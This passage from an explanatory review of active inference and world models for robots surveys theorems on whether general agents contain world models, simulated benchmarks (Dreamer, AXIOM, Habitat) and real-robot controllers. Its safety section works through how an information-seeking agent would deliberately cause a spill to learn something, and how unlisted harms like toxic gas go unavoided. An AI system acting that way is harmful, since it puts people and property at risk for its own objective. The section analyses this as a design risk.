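The arm that always grips firmly qualifies, but its belief could be just that the pot is either full or empty. Virgo and colleagues accept that a model may be trivial in this way, and point out that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. Their theorem therefore supports a way of describing agents, much as the free energy principle does, but does not imply that engineers should build in a predictor.

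In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) try to make Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem useful for modern AI. They treat good regulation as a one-to-one match between the states of the regulator and those of the system. This is more than Conant and Ashby proved, since their theorem allows a regulator to give many system events the same response. A regulator with too few states confuses situations that need different responses, while one with far too many can no longer usefully compare its states with the system's.

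Alicea and colleagues then look for conditions that break the match. One is a simulated sandpile, where grains accumulate quietly and then fall in avalanches of very different sizes. A regulator that has mostly seen quiet periods can model them well and still fail when an avalanche comes. Another is a learner that meets alternating forces, so that each new phase partly overwrites what it learned before. Both examples are illustrations rather than tests of a trained robot. The final version appeared in May 2026, and its abstract, which JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026) reproduces, presents the theorem as a "potential approach" to developing world models, rather than as proof that agents need them.

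### What a general agent's policy contains

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proves a theorem about models that make predictions. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities P of moving from one state to another after each action. Every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sees the full state. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, but for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

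Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to move the ball succeed with probability 0.7. An experimenter asks for ten attempts, returns the ball after each one, and lets the robot choose whether to aim for at most r successes or more than r. An optimal robot aims for more than r when r is 6 or lower. It switches at r = 7, because the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62. The experimenter can infer from the switching point alone that the success probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

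The error bound shrinks as goals include more sub-goals. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 with 101. For a one-in-a-thousand event, however, the bound with 101 sub-goals is almost five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know very little about rare events. The theorem also gives no useful bound for agents that can only pursue immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities.

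A simplified version of the method was tested on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A robot at a table doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well, because it cannot see into a closed pot or restore a dish it has broken. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses hidden states, but irreversible damage remains a problem for the original proof. The theorem also applies only to agents that succeed at a wide range of multi-step goals, so a robot that only puts one ball on one dish may get by without a world model. The proof doesn't imply that an agent uses its world model for planning or minimises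 free energy. Richens and colleagues still see their result as support for active inference's assumption that agents have world models.

They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that engineers might as well build the model explicitly. But the theorem also implies that if a network trained only to act becomes general enough, its policy will already contain a world model, so engineers could equally take it as a reason not to build one explicitly.

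### The case for direct policies

Supporters of direct policies would train one large network, such as a vision-language-action model, to choose actions directly, and leave any modelling to it. Rodney Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model is an early version of this view. Richens and colleagues accept that model-free agents that generalise across many tasks have largely confirmed it. Wen, who is more sceptical, gives the examples of RT-2, which handles kitchen tools from vision alone, and RoboCat, which adapts to dozens of new tasks through fine-tuning.

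The argument for training a policy directly, without a separate world model, has some force. Learning an accurate model of a real kitchen is very hard, and a planner can do no better than its model allows. A policy only has to select an action, which may be much simpler. Supporters can also point to language models, which gained many abilities from larger-scale training without anyone designing a separate module for each. Networks can develop representations of the world that nobody built in. One trained on the moves of a board game came to represent the state of the board.

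Wen replies that the robot demonstrations use short tasks in highly controlled settings. The same is true of Fujii and Murata's table, so the objection doesn't favour active inference. An explicit model has a more practical advantage. An engineer can use it to predict what an action would do before the robot takes it, and can reuse it for a new goal. Engineers could in principle extract such predictions from a direct policy, but Richens and colleagues have done so only in very small environments.

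The two camps are also less separate than they were. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that world action models, such as DreamZero, make the distinction between predicting the world and generating actions less clear. Benchmarks on real tasks can show more than these general arguments about how much explicit prediction a robot needs.

### Would such agents be safer?

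Proponents also claim that these designs would be safer. Wen expects an agent with an explicit model to be easier to inspect, and safety goals to work better as preferences inside the agent than as penalties added to a reward. De Vries argues that an agent with only a "novelty" signal can tell that it is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about. An agent with a probability distribution over hidden states can work out which observation would help, as the laboratory robot does when it measures acidity first. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from an opaque agent to help check its plans.

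Whether a person can inspect the beliefs depends on how the engineer builds the model. In a small handwritten model, one variable may represent whether the ball is in the pot, and a person can read its probability. In a model like Dreamer's, the state is a long list of unlabeled numbers. In Wen's proposal, the beliefs are sentences from a language model, but the paper does not show that those sentences determine what the agent does.

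Designers can also get preferences wrong, just as they can with rewards. If mixing two reagents releases a toxic gas and nobody has listed gas as something to avoid, expected free energy gives the robot no reason to avoid it. Wen acknowledges that agents that form their own objectives raise concerns about value alignment, meaning whether their goals match what people want, and recommends staged deployment with monitoring. In the laboratory example, asking a person is only the second choice.

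Seeking information can be dangerous, because the score trades it off against harm. Suppose Wen's weight of 0.95 is a preference probability for no spill, with 0.05 for a spill. A certain spill then scores 2.94 nats worse than no spill, while an action that reveals which of 20 equally likely possibilities is true gains 3.00 nats. The agent would therefore cause a spill to learn the answer rather than take a safe action that taught it nothing. A designer can raise the weight, but then has to judge how much information the agent could ever gain from an action. A hard rule against spills would avoid this problem, but it would be the kind of external constraint that Wen hopes to do without.

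Zou, a researcher at the University of York, raises a further objection to world models, arguing that predicting what will happen is not the same as having justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. A driverless car's model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Safety engineers also need to know how the risk changes if visibility falls or a sensor degrades, and whether the conditions under which they tested the car still hold. Models trained for prediction do not usually represent this information explicitly. Extracting a model from a capable agent does not fill this gap either. The error bound that Richens and colleagues prove is loosest for rare events, relative to their probability, and many serious accidents are rare.

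## What has been shown in simulation?

In simulation, active inference agents have solved mazes and simple video games, and one has done household chores more reliably than a system trained by reinforcement learning. World-model agents have gone further in games, usually with much more experience. Nearly all of these tests are closed-loop. Simulators also let researchers change only an agent's objective, so they can directly test what information gain contributes.

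### Mazes, poles and cars

The first test problems for active inference, such as the T-maze, were small enough to write out as tables of probabilities. To handle larger problems, researchers replaced the tables with neural networks and tested the agents on standard reinforcement learning tasks. In 2021, Lanillos and colleagues reported that such agents matched the best model-based reinforcement learning on tasks like balancing a pole on a moving cart and landing a simulated spacecraft.

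The mountain car problem gives an idea of the scale of these simulations. A car in a valley has to build up momentum before it can get over the hill. In *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020), the agent received only a noisy reading of the car's position, so it had to infer the velocity. Its networks had 20 hidden neurons, and its state was a list of four numbers. It looked 90 steps ahead and could change course every 30 steps. The researchers also gave it considerable help by driving the car up the hill by hand and setting the state in which that drive ended as the agent's preferred state.

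Car racing is harder because the agent sees only the screen. In *Deep Active Inference for Pixel-Based Discrete Control*, van Hoeffelen and Lanillos (2021) trained an active inference agent on this task. It did about as well as deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method with no world model, but worse than other agents that had world models.

### Ten simple games

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent from VERSES AI, the company Friston represented at Davos, that learns games without neural networks. Its designers built in the assumption that a scene consists of objects. One part of its model groups the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, a colour and a size, and another sorts the objects into types. A third stores simple movements, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. A fourth learns which movement and reward to expect when particular objects come close together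 and the agent takes a particular action.

When nothing in its model explains a new event, the agent adds an entry for it. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge entries. For example, if it has lost points each time a ball hit the bottom of the screen, it can merge the entries for those events and expect to lose points wherever a ball hits the bottom.

The VERSES team designed ten games, drawn in single-colour shapes, that a person can learn within minutes, and tested AXIOM on them. It trained two other agents on the same games for comparison, DreamerV3 and BBF, the latter being one of the most data-efficient agents without a world model. Each agent had 10,000 steps of play, and the team ran each agent on each game with ten different random seeds. The table gives the mean total reward for these agents and for a version of AXIOM that scored actions without information gain.

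| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

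AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better of the two in Aviate and Jump. The team describes it as at least on par in every game, but it had the lowest mean of the three in Cross and Drive. It used at most 1.6 million parameters and took 18 milliseconds per step to update its model, compared with 420 million and 221 milliseconds for DreamerV3. In the games where BBF and DreamerV3 looked no better than random, both improved with more practice, so the results compare how fast the agents learn, not how well they can eventually play.

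The version without information gain had a higher mean score than the full agent in eight of the ten games, and it beat both rivals in nine. Many of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs, and information gain helped in Bounce. The team's explanation is that information gain draws the agent to states where it learns a lot but loses points, which lowers its total score. AXIOM's lead over deep learning therefore seems to come more from its assumptions about objects than from information gain.

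The team acknowledges that people engineered those assumptions. Such knowledge helped in another test, where the researchers told the agent how close two objects must be to interact and tuned that distance for each game. The agent's mean score rose in nine games out of ten.

### From Atari to Minecraft

The Dreamer agents have played much richer games. Hafner and colleagues kept DreamerV3's settings fixed throughout and compared it with methods that were often designed or tuned for one benchmark.

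| Benchmark | Experience | DreamerV3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | 200 million frames | Better than MuZero, Rainbow and IQN |
| ProcGen, 16 games with random levels | 50 million frames | Level with PPG |
| DMLab, 30 tasks in 3D scenes | 100 million frames | Better than IMPALA and R2D2+ with 1 billion steps |
| Atari100k, 26 games | 400,000 frames | Better than IRIS and SPR, but behind EfficientZero |
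| Control from images, 20 tasks | 1 million steps | Better than DrQ-v2 and CURL |
| Control from joint and body readings, 18 tasks | 500,000 steps | Better than D4PG, DMPO and MPO |

Two hundred million Atari frames equal about 39 days of continuous play, while 400,000 frames equal about two hours. Hafner and colleagues note that EfficientZero, which scores highest with 400,000 frames, restarts levels early to vary its data, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

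Hafner and colleagues' most prominent result was in Minecraft, where a player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the player has to work through a sequence of 12 items, gathering materials and making tools. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Training used no human data and took nine days on a single graphics processor. Several rival algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Hafner and colleagues did use a setting from earlier work that makes blocks easier to break, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random has trouble holding a key down long enough to break one.

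Dreamer 4, the latest version listed on Hafner's website, learned Minecraft without playing it. Hafner and colleagues gave it 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, and it practised only in sequences predicted by its own world model. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven. People who know the game take about 20 minutes on average to find one.

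The comparison agents also learned only from recordings. A vision-language-action model built on Google's Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. OpenAI's VPT, which had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, mostly got no further than sticks, which it made in 53% of episodes. Dreamer 4 did better after reinforcement learning in imagination than when it only copied the contractors, especially on the hardest items. The researchers guided Dreamer 4 with a fixed list of intermediate goals on the way to a diamond.

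The 0.7% and DreamerV3's figure measure different things, so the lower number doesn't mean a step back. DreamerV3's figure counts agents that found at least one diamond at some point in 100 million steps of practice. The 0.7% counts single episodes in which an agent found a diamond without ever having practised in the game, and that agent also had to operate the crafting menus with a mouse.

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model on its own by having a person play inside it. The player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and could complete 14. In Oasis, the best earlier model they tested, the player could complete only five, and the model tended to fill the scene with structures the player had never built. However, Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds. A model with that limit would have no record of a ball put in a pot ten seconds earlier.

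### Chores in a simulated apartment

The most robot-like simulated test of active inference also comes from VERSES. Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, used the Habitat Benchmark, which puts a simulated Fetch robot in furnished apartments. The Fetch has a wheeled base, an arm with seven joints and a gripper. The benchmark has three tasks:

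- In TidyHouse, the robot moves five objects to new places.
- In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts one back.
- In SetTable, it fetches a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge.

Their system is a stack of models in which the actions at one level become the preferences of the level below. When the robot has to fetch the apple, the top level estimates where the robot and the apple are and selects a skill, such as taking something from a fridge. A path planner then finds a route to the fridge. The next level selects a direction from which to reach for the apple, and switches to another if the first fails. At the bottom, a continuous controller like the one for a single joint drives the wheels and the arm together, so the robot can roll closer when its arm is too short. The system also builds a 3D map from its depth cameras to steer around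 obstacles.

It succeeded in 66.5% of attempts on average, against 54.7% for the best learned baseline, which trained a separate policy for each skill. Almost all of that lead came from two tasks, PrepareGroceries (77% against 64%) and SetTable (50% against 29%). In TidyHouse the rates were 72.5% and 71%, a gap that chance could easily produce over 100 episodes.

SetTable has eight stages, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. A 50% success rate therefore corresponds to about 92% per stage, and 29% to about 86%, so a modest improvement in each skill is enough to explain the difference.

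The baseline needed 100 million steps of practice for each of seven skills. Pezzato and colleagues did no training, and instead tuned each skill by hand over a few episodes before testing the robot in apartments it had not seen. This saves a great deal of computation, but people had to supply some of what the baseline learned. They wrote each skill as a fixed series of goals, such as unfolding the arm, moving above the object, gripping it and backing away.

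The simulator and the researchers also gave the robot a lot of help:

- If the gripper closed within 15 cm of an object, the object snapped to it.
- The robot received the starting position and the destination of every object.
- It received the floor map, and the state of every door and drawer.
- A signal told it whether it was holding something.

Pezzato and colleagues planned paths with standard A*, a search algorithm from 1968, instead of active inference because the rooms do not change and the robot already knows where the objects are. They describe the floor map and the door and drawer states as privileged information and plan to remove both.

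The snapping rule is the most generous of these. The baseline had it too, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but it removes much of what makes household work hard for a robot. If the gripper had to close on each object, and succeeded nine times in ten with no second attempt, the success rate on TidyHouse, which has five objects, would fall from 72.5% to about 43%.

It is also hard to tell how much of the lead is due to active inference. The baseline relied on an outside planner that ran its skills in a fixed order without checking whether each had worked. The active inference system detected failures and tried again. An ordinary program could have let the baseline retry too, which might have closed much of the gap.

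### Staying by the food

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares objectives rather than whole systems. An agent lives on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. It loses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 when it finds food, and dies at zero. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can see whether a source has food only when standing at that source.

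One version of the agent followed active inference. It preferred all states equally except having no energy, which it strongly avoided. Another followed the maximum occupancy principle, which Moreno-Bote helped to develop. An agent following this principle has no preferences and tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. While it is alive, each step can add at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, of variety, because it has five possible actions. Once dead, it can add no more, so it avoids starving without being told to. Both versions updated their beliefs about the food in the same way.

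The active inference agent mostly settled beside one of the two food sources and lived a long time. The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between them, and went more directly to food when its energy ran low. The active inference agent chose each action with probability proportional to exp(−dG), so how far it strayed depended on the precision d, which the researchers set. With d at 0.5, its time was as spread out as if it had been divided evenly among 15 squares. With d at 10, that fell to about two squares, and the agent lived longer. With d at 0.8, the two agents had similar lifespans and their actions were about equally random, but the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent.

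The form of expected free energy explains much of this. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used the version that penalises ambiguous observations. At every step the agent gets one reading about each source, and unless it is beside that source, the reading is a coin toss, with an ambiguity of 0.69 nats. So the total ambiguity is 0.69 nats beside one source and 1.39 in the open. Crossing the grid takes the agent through seven open squares, which together add about 4.9 nats compared with staying put, before any discounting. The agent therefore tends to stay beside one source, even though it becomes less and less sure about the other.

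Staying near food meets the agent's own standard, because it prefers to stay alive and has no preference about travel. Comparing how widely agents range also favours an objective that rewards variety. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more in a world where uncertainty is spread over many places, but they did not test this.

### Learning what sentences mean

Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology found a clearer benefit from curiosity. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) describes a robot that existed only in a physics simulator. It looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm with two joints, a camera of 16 by 16 pixels and 16 touch sensors.

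In each attempt the robot receives a command such as "push red cube" and has 30 steps to complete it. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands, of which the robot practised only 60. It earned a reward for carrying out the command. The simulator also gave it an always accurate sentence naming whatever it had actually achieved, so an attempt to push the red pillar that ended beside the green cone could still teach it what "be near green cone" means.

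The robot's objective combined the reward with a term for acting unpredictably and a term for curiosity, which measured how much each new observation changed the robot's beliefs. After 60,000 rounds of practice, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised. Those without curiosity carried out 41%, and needed 120,000 rounds to reach 80.8%. Tinker and colleagues also tried Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, which did much worse, though they say they were not trying to show that their design is better than others.

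Vocabulary size mattered even more. With only 48 possible commands, of which the robots practised 16, success on new commands fell to 29%. Tinker and colleagues take this as a sign that a richer set of combinations helps a learner generalise. The larger vocabulary also gave the robots more examples of each word, about ten practised commands per verb instead of four, which might account for some of the improvement.

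In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. When told to watch the magenta pillar, the robot had to go near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten robots learned the exceptions, then lost them as they picked up the general pattern, and later recovered. Children go through a similar phase with irregular verbs, when they start saying "goed" after having said "went". The final success rate on the swapped commands averaged 51% and ranged from 5% to 90%.

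### Comparing systems and comparing objectives

Each of these studies shows that an algorithm works on a problem that people have fully specified, including the help given to the agent. Pezzato and colleagues' 66.5% success rate is for tidying when grasping is very easy, and AXIOM's scores are for worlds made of plain coloured shapes.

When two whole systems compete, as in the Habitat and AXIOM tests, they differ in too many ways to credit a win to any one part. Researchers learn more about an objective by changing only the objective, which is easy in a simulator because every version of the agent can face the same situation thousands of times. Such tests of information gain have given mixed results. Nuijten and colleagues' agents could solve the T-maze only with epistemic priors, and Tinker and colleagues' robots learned about twice as fast with curiosity, but AXIOM usually scored higher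 without information gain.

One explanation that fits all three is that curiosity helps when success depends on information the agent has to find, and lowers the score when the reward is in plain view and the agent has little practice. Nobody has tested this explanation across a wide range of environments, so designers can't yet use these experiments to predict whether curiosity would help or hurt a robot in a real kitchen.

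## What have active inference controllers done on real robots?

Physical robots controlled by active inference have reached for objects, carried bottles, moved balls between dishes and driven across a furnished room. Most of these experiments tested low-level control, in which a robot moves its joints until its sensor readings match its predictions. Few tested whether a robot does better at a task when it seeks information. In the clearest result of that kind, a small wheeled robot reached its goal far more often with information gain than without it when it started with an uncertain estimate of its position.

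### From simulated arms to the iCub

Jun Tani's group was already working with real robots while Friston was developing the free energy principle. According to Lanillos and colleagues, the group trained a recurrent network to predict what a robot would see and feel during a set of basic movements, and the robot could switch to the right movement when its surroundings changed. Because the network did not assign probabilities, it was a forerunner of active inference rather than an example of it.

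At first, Friston's own equations took too long to compute to control real robots. *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference* (Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato, 2019) describes a 2016 study that computed a simulated arm's movements in advance, and a 2018 thesis in which each update took about a second, whereas an industrial arm may need a thousand updates a second.

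Free energy methods were used for perception on a physical robot before they were used for control. In 2018, Pablo Lanillos and Gordon Cheng used free energy to estimate the pose of a real UR5, an industrial arm, but the arm did not act on the estimates. They first fitted a Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates its own uncertainty, to learn what each sensor should read in each pose. The robot then adjusted its pose estimate until the prediction errors were as small as possible. The estimate improved with each kind of sensor, and the method still worked when one was lost. When the experimenters gave the robot conflicting visual and tactile signals, it was prone to illusions like those people have about their own bodies.

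A year later, Lanillos, Cheng and Guillermo Oliver combined perception and action on the iCub, a child-sized humanoid. The iCub reached with both arms, followed an object with its head, and reached for and grasped a moving object. Its goals were positions in space or in the camera image, and the controller converted them into joint speeds. Because the controller commanded speeds instead of torques, it did not need a model of the robot's weight and mechanics. Lanillos and colleagues report that the controller coped with sensor noise, but they give no success rates or comparison with another controller.

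Their survey also covers a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flying in wind. Gusts cause errors that persist from one moment to the next, but many standard methods assume they don't. A free energy method that allows for such errors learned a model that predicted the drone's outputs more accurately than rival methods did. The experiment measured the accuracy of these predictions, not how well the drone flew.

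Active inference has also controlled wheeled robots. A KUKA youBot drove along an aisle using a model learned from camera images. In a retail setting, robots with arms did jobs such as stocking an empty shelf. A behaviour tree, which is a branching plan of subtasks, supplied the preferences, and active inference chose the actions. The robots could repeat an action that had failed or skip one that was no longer necessary. The retail work tested the choice between discrete actions, with a person supplying the structure of the task.

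### Torque control on the Panda arm

The most careful measurements of low-level control come from the Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. Pezzato and colleagues gave it an active inference controller that predicts each joint will be at its target and adjusts the torque to make the prediction true. They compared it with a model reference adaptive controller, which keeps changing its gains so that each joint moves like a chosen ideal system. Neither controller uses a model of the arm's mechanics. The active inference controller has six parameters to tune regardless of the number of joints, while the adaptive controller has 17 per joint, or 119 for the Panda.

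The researchers tuned both controllers in a simulator with a deliberately inaccurate model of the arm, in which the links were simple boxes and each link's mass was uncertain by 20%. They then ran both controllers on the real arm without retuning, sending it a new set of joint angles every six seconds, as in a pick-and-place job. The other controller immediately triggered a safety stop. The active inference controller reached its targets, though the arm jittered at first, most visibly at the sixth joint.

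The controller did move from simulation to the robot without retuning in that test, but the test was narrow. The real Panda cancels its own weight, which the controller had to do in simulation, so the real arm was easier to control in one respect. This also made the arm jitter, because the controller was reacting faster than it needed to. The test used no camera, so it did not involve the differences between simulated and real images. The researchers retuned both controllers before the arm picked up any bottles.

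In the bottle test, the arm lifted and placed a nearly empty bottle of about 0.1 kg and a full one of about 0.7 kg. Both controllers adapted to the extra weight, and the active inference controller settled faster and oscillated less. Pezzato and colleagues plot the joint angles but do not report the number of trials or a success rate. They also did not test a PID controller, the type most similar to their own.

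Baioumy and colleagues tested learning on the same type of arm and found that the 2019 controller's performance depended heavily on its starting values. Tripling the precision of the agent's model of its own movement, from 0.1 to 0.3, raised the average error in a pick-and-place task from 0.028 to 0.088, and the arm never settled. When the controller updated its time constant and sensor precisions during the task, the error was 0.025. With payloads of 1, 2 and 3 kg (the Panda's maximum), the errors were 0.020 to 0.021 with updating and 0.024 to 0.029 without it.

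The paper shows both a real and a simulated Panda and does not specify which produced these errors. Its error formula also measures the distance from the target to the believed joint angle rather than the actual one. Since this type of controller pulls its belief towards the target, the true errors may be larger. Updating the time constant changes how strong that pull is, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

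Meo, Franzese and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation through prediction*, ran a broader comparison on a real Panda arm. One version of their controller combined the joint sensors with the position of the arm's tip, and the other combined them with a camera image. The researchers had the arm reach four poses in turn under each of five conditions, without retuning. In the conditions hardest for a controller with a fixed model, they attached a half-full bottle whose water sloshed about, or tied an elastic band between two parts of the arm.

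They were compared with the 2019 controller, a later version designed to keep the target from biasing its position estimate, and two standard methods, model predictive control and impedance control. Model predictive control uses a model of the arm to plan a short way ahead, and impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring attached to the target. The table gives the average error (root mean square) in thousandths of a radian, and 10 of these is a little over half a degree.

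| Condition | 2019 controller | Unbiased version | Joints + tip position | Joints + camera | Model predictive | Impedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.04 | 3.28 | 3.09 | 3.18 | 24.1 | 9.45 |
| Half-full bottle | 7.23 | 3.38 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 44.3 | 19.5 |
| Elastic band | 5.41 | 4.10 | 3.20 | 3.65 | 33.1 | 15.4 |
| Pushes from a person | 4.07 | 3.32 | 3.13 | 3.62 | 220 | 9.76 |
| Noisy joint readings | 4.91 | 3.03 | 3.40 | 2.38 | 49.5 | 4.84 |

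One of the two new controllers had the lowest error in every condition, but their advantage over the unbiased version was small compared with the spread of the errors. Their advantage over the two standard methods was large, but those methods missed their targets even under normal conditions because their model of the arm was inaccurate. The active inference controllers don't need such a model and, like a PI controller, they remove lasting errors.

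The camera contributed little to accuracy. Without it, the error rose from 3.18 to 3.21, and the arm moved more smoothly because the controller could run at 1,000 updates a second instead of 120. The researchers had put a black background behind the arm to make the images easier to reconstruct. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of controller tolerates changes to the arm. It did not test planning or information seeking, because the researchers supplied the target for every sensor.

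### The pot and the ball, measured

Fujii and Murata gave their arm a harder problem: choosing a movement that would lead to the scene in a goal image. They trained it on demonstrations in which a person steered the arm through two of eight basic movements in a row, such as opening the pot and then moving a ball. They recorded five demonstrations of each workable pair, of which there were 36 with one ball on the table and 72 with two.

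Three networks learned from these recordings. The first is a world model much like Dreamer's, but its state has a slow part and a fast part. In networks of this type, each unit keeps a share of its old value at every step:

h_t = (1 − 1/τ)h_{t−1} + (1/τ)u_t

Here u_t is the new input and τ is a time constant, which Fujii and Murata set to 32 for the slow part and 4 for the fast part. Without feedback between units, a slow unit would keep about 20% of its original value after fifty steps, and a fast unit less than a millionth. They expected the slow part to track the positions of the balls and the lid, and the fast part to handle momentary detail.

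The second network compresses a fifty-step movement, which lasts about ten seconds, into a short code. It picks the closest of eight stored patterns, then adds the closest of eight more to account for what the first left out. This gives 64 combinations, which Fujii and Murata call abstract actions. The third network takes the current state and an abstract action, and directly predicts the slow state fifty steps later. It learned this from the first network's imagined rollouts.

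The controller predicts the outcome of each of the 64 abstract actions, scores them by expected free energy, and carries out the one with the lowest score. Scoring all 64 takes 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when the world model predicts every movement step by step. The system avoids exponential growth in the number of action sequences by limiting the arm to movements like those in the demonstrations.

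The researchers ran 164 trials, 140 with a ball and 24 with the lid. A trial succeeded if the object was in the right place within fifty steps. The main baseline was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a movement, given the latest two images and the goal image. The other two baselines were versions of the researchers' own system with a part removed.

| Success rate (%) | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening the lid | Closing the lid | All trials |
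|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 70.7 |
| Diffusion policy | 18.6 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 24.4 |
| No slow and fast levels | 41.4 | 51.4 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 51.2 |
| No single-jump prediction | 40.0 | 21.4 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 37.2 |

The total for the version without slow and fast levels differs slightly from the 49.4% that its other figures give if the trials were split evenly between the two balls and between opening and closing, as the other rows imply. The ranking is the same either way. Each lid task had only about 12 trials, so the full system's apparent disadvantage at opening the lid amounts to one trial.

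Predicting in a single jump made the arm both faster and more successful, and both reduced versions made less consistent predictions than the full system. The diffusion policy often failed to grasp or place the object. Its 24.4% success rate is weak evidence about diffusion policies in general, because the team implemented it themselves and it was the only outside method in the comparison. The comparisons between versions of the system are more informative, and they support its way of modelling time. They don't show how much active inference contributed, because all three versions chose actions by expected free energy.

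Most of the full system's failures came from wrong predictions. The arm sometimes closed its gripper on nothing, moved to the goal and "placed" a ball it wasn't holding, because its model had predicted that the ball would end up there. In one case, the model predicted red balls on both the dish and the pan when the table held only a blue one. The abstract action was moving a ball from the pot to the pan, and nobody had demonstrated it with an empty pot, so the model had learned that this movement makes a ball appear.

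### Lifting the lid to look

The 164 trials tested whether the arm could reach a goal. Fujii and Murata tested information seeking separately, with the blue ball in the pan and the lid on the pot . They compared the scores of two abstract actions, moving the blue ball to the dish and opening the lid. The score was

G = −I + γE

where I is the information gain, E is the squared difference between the predicted image and the goal image, and γ is the precision of the preferences.

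| γ | Move the blue ball | Open the lid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 |

With γ at 100, the arm moved the ball. When the researchers lowered γ by a factor of a million, it opened the lid. Working backwards from the four scores gives an information gain of about 4.7 nats for moving the ball and 6.3 for opening the lid, so the arm should switch when γ falls to about 0.0015. At 100, the goal term differs between the two actions by more than 100,000 and the information gain by only 1.5, so the arm in effect chooses the movement whose predicted image best matches the goal.

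The experiment shows that the learned model assigns a higher information gain to opening a closed pot than to moving a visible ball. A person decided when the arm should look by changing γ, so the experiment doesn't show that the arm can make that decision itself. It also doesn't show that looking was useful, because no task depended on what was in the pot. Fujii and Murata acknowledge both limits and plan to test tasks that require exploration.

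They also ran the system on CALVIN, the simulated benchmark, where its lead over a diffusion policy was much smaller, with an average success rate of 37.5% against 34.8%. Results varied widely by task. The active inference system did better with the drawer (93.8% against 68.3%) and the slider (43.8% against 1.6%), but it never switched the light bulb, which the diffusion policy did in 52.6% of attempts. It also did slightly worse with a small LED. Its advantage on the real table therefore did not carry over to every kind of task, even with the same settings.

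### Finding the way across a room

In a March 2026 talk, *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, Murata argues that current robots trained on demonstrations repeat the same action because they have not learned to explore. The talk's physical evidence on exploration comes from a second study by the same laboratory, which tested whether looking around helps a robot finish a task.

In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues (2025) put a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, in a room of about 4.7 by 6.3 metres. Desks and black chairs lined three of the walls, so a robot facing a wall saw much the same thing from many places. A person drove the robot around with no goal in mind for 100 minutes to collect training data. The robot's task was to find the place shown in a goal image.

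Like the arm's, the robot's world model has slow and fast states. A diffusion policy proposes eight movements of 64 steps each, the world model predicts where each leads, and the robot carries out the first half of the one with the lowest expected free energy. The policy was trained on the recorded driving, so information gain can only affect the choice among movements that resemble what a person did.

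The researchers tested three starting positions, each facing either into the room or towards the wall, with three goals each, and ran each of these 18 cases twice. They also tested an otherwise identical version of the robot that ignored information gain, and two existing navigation policies, NoMaD and FlowNav.

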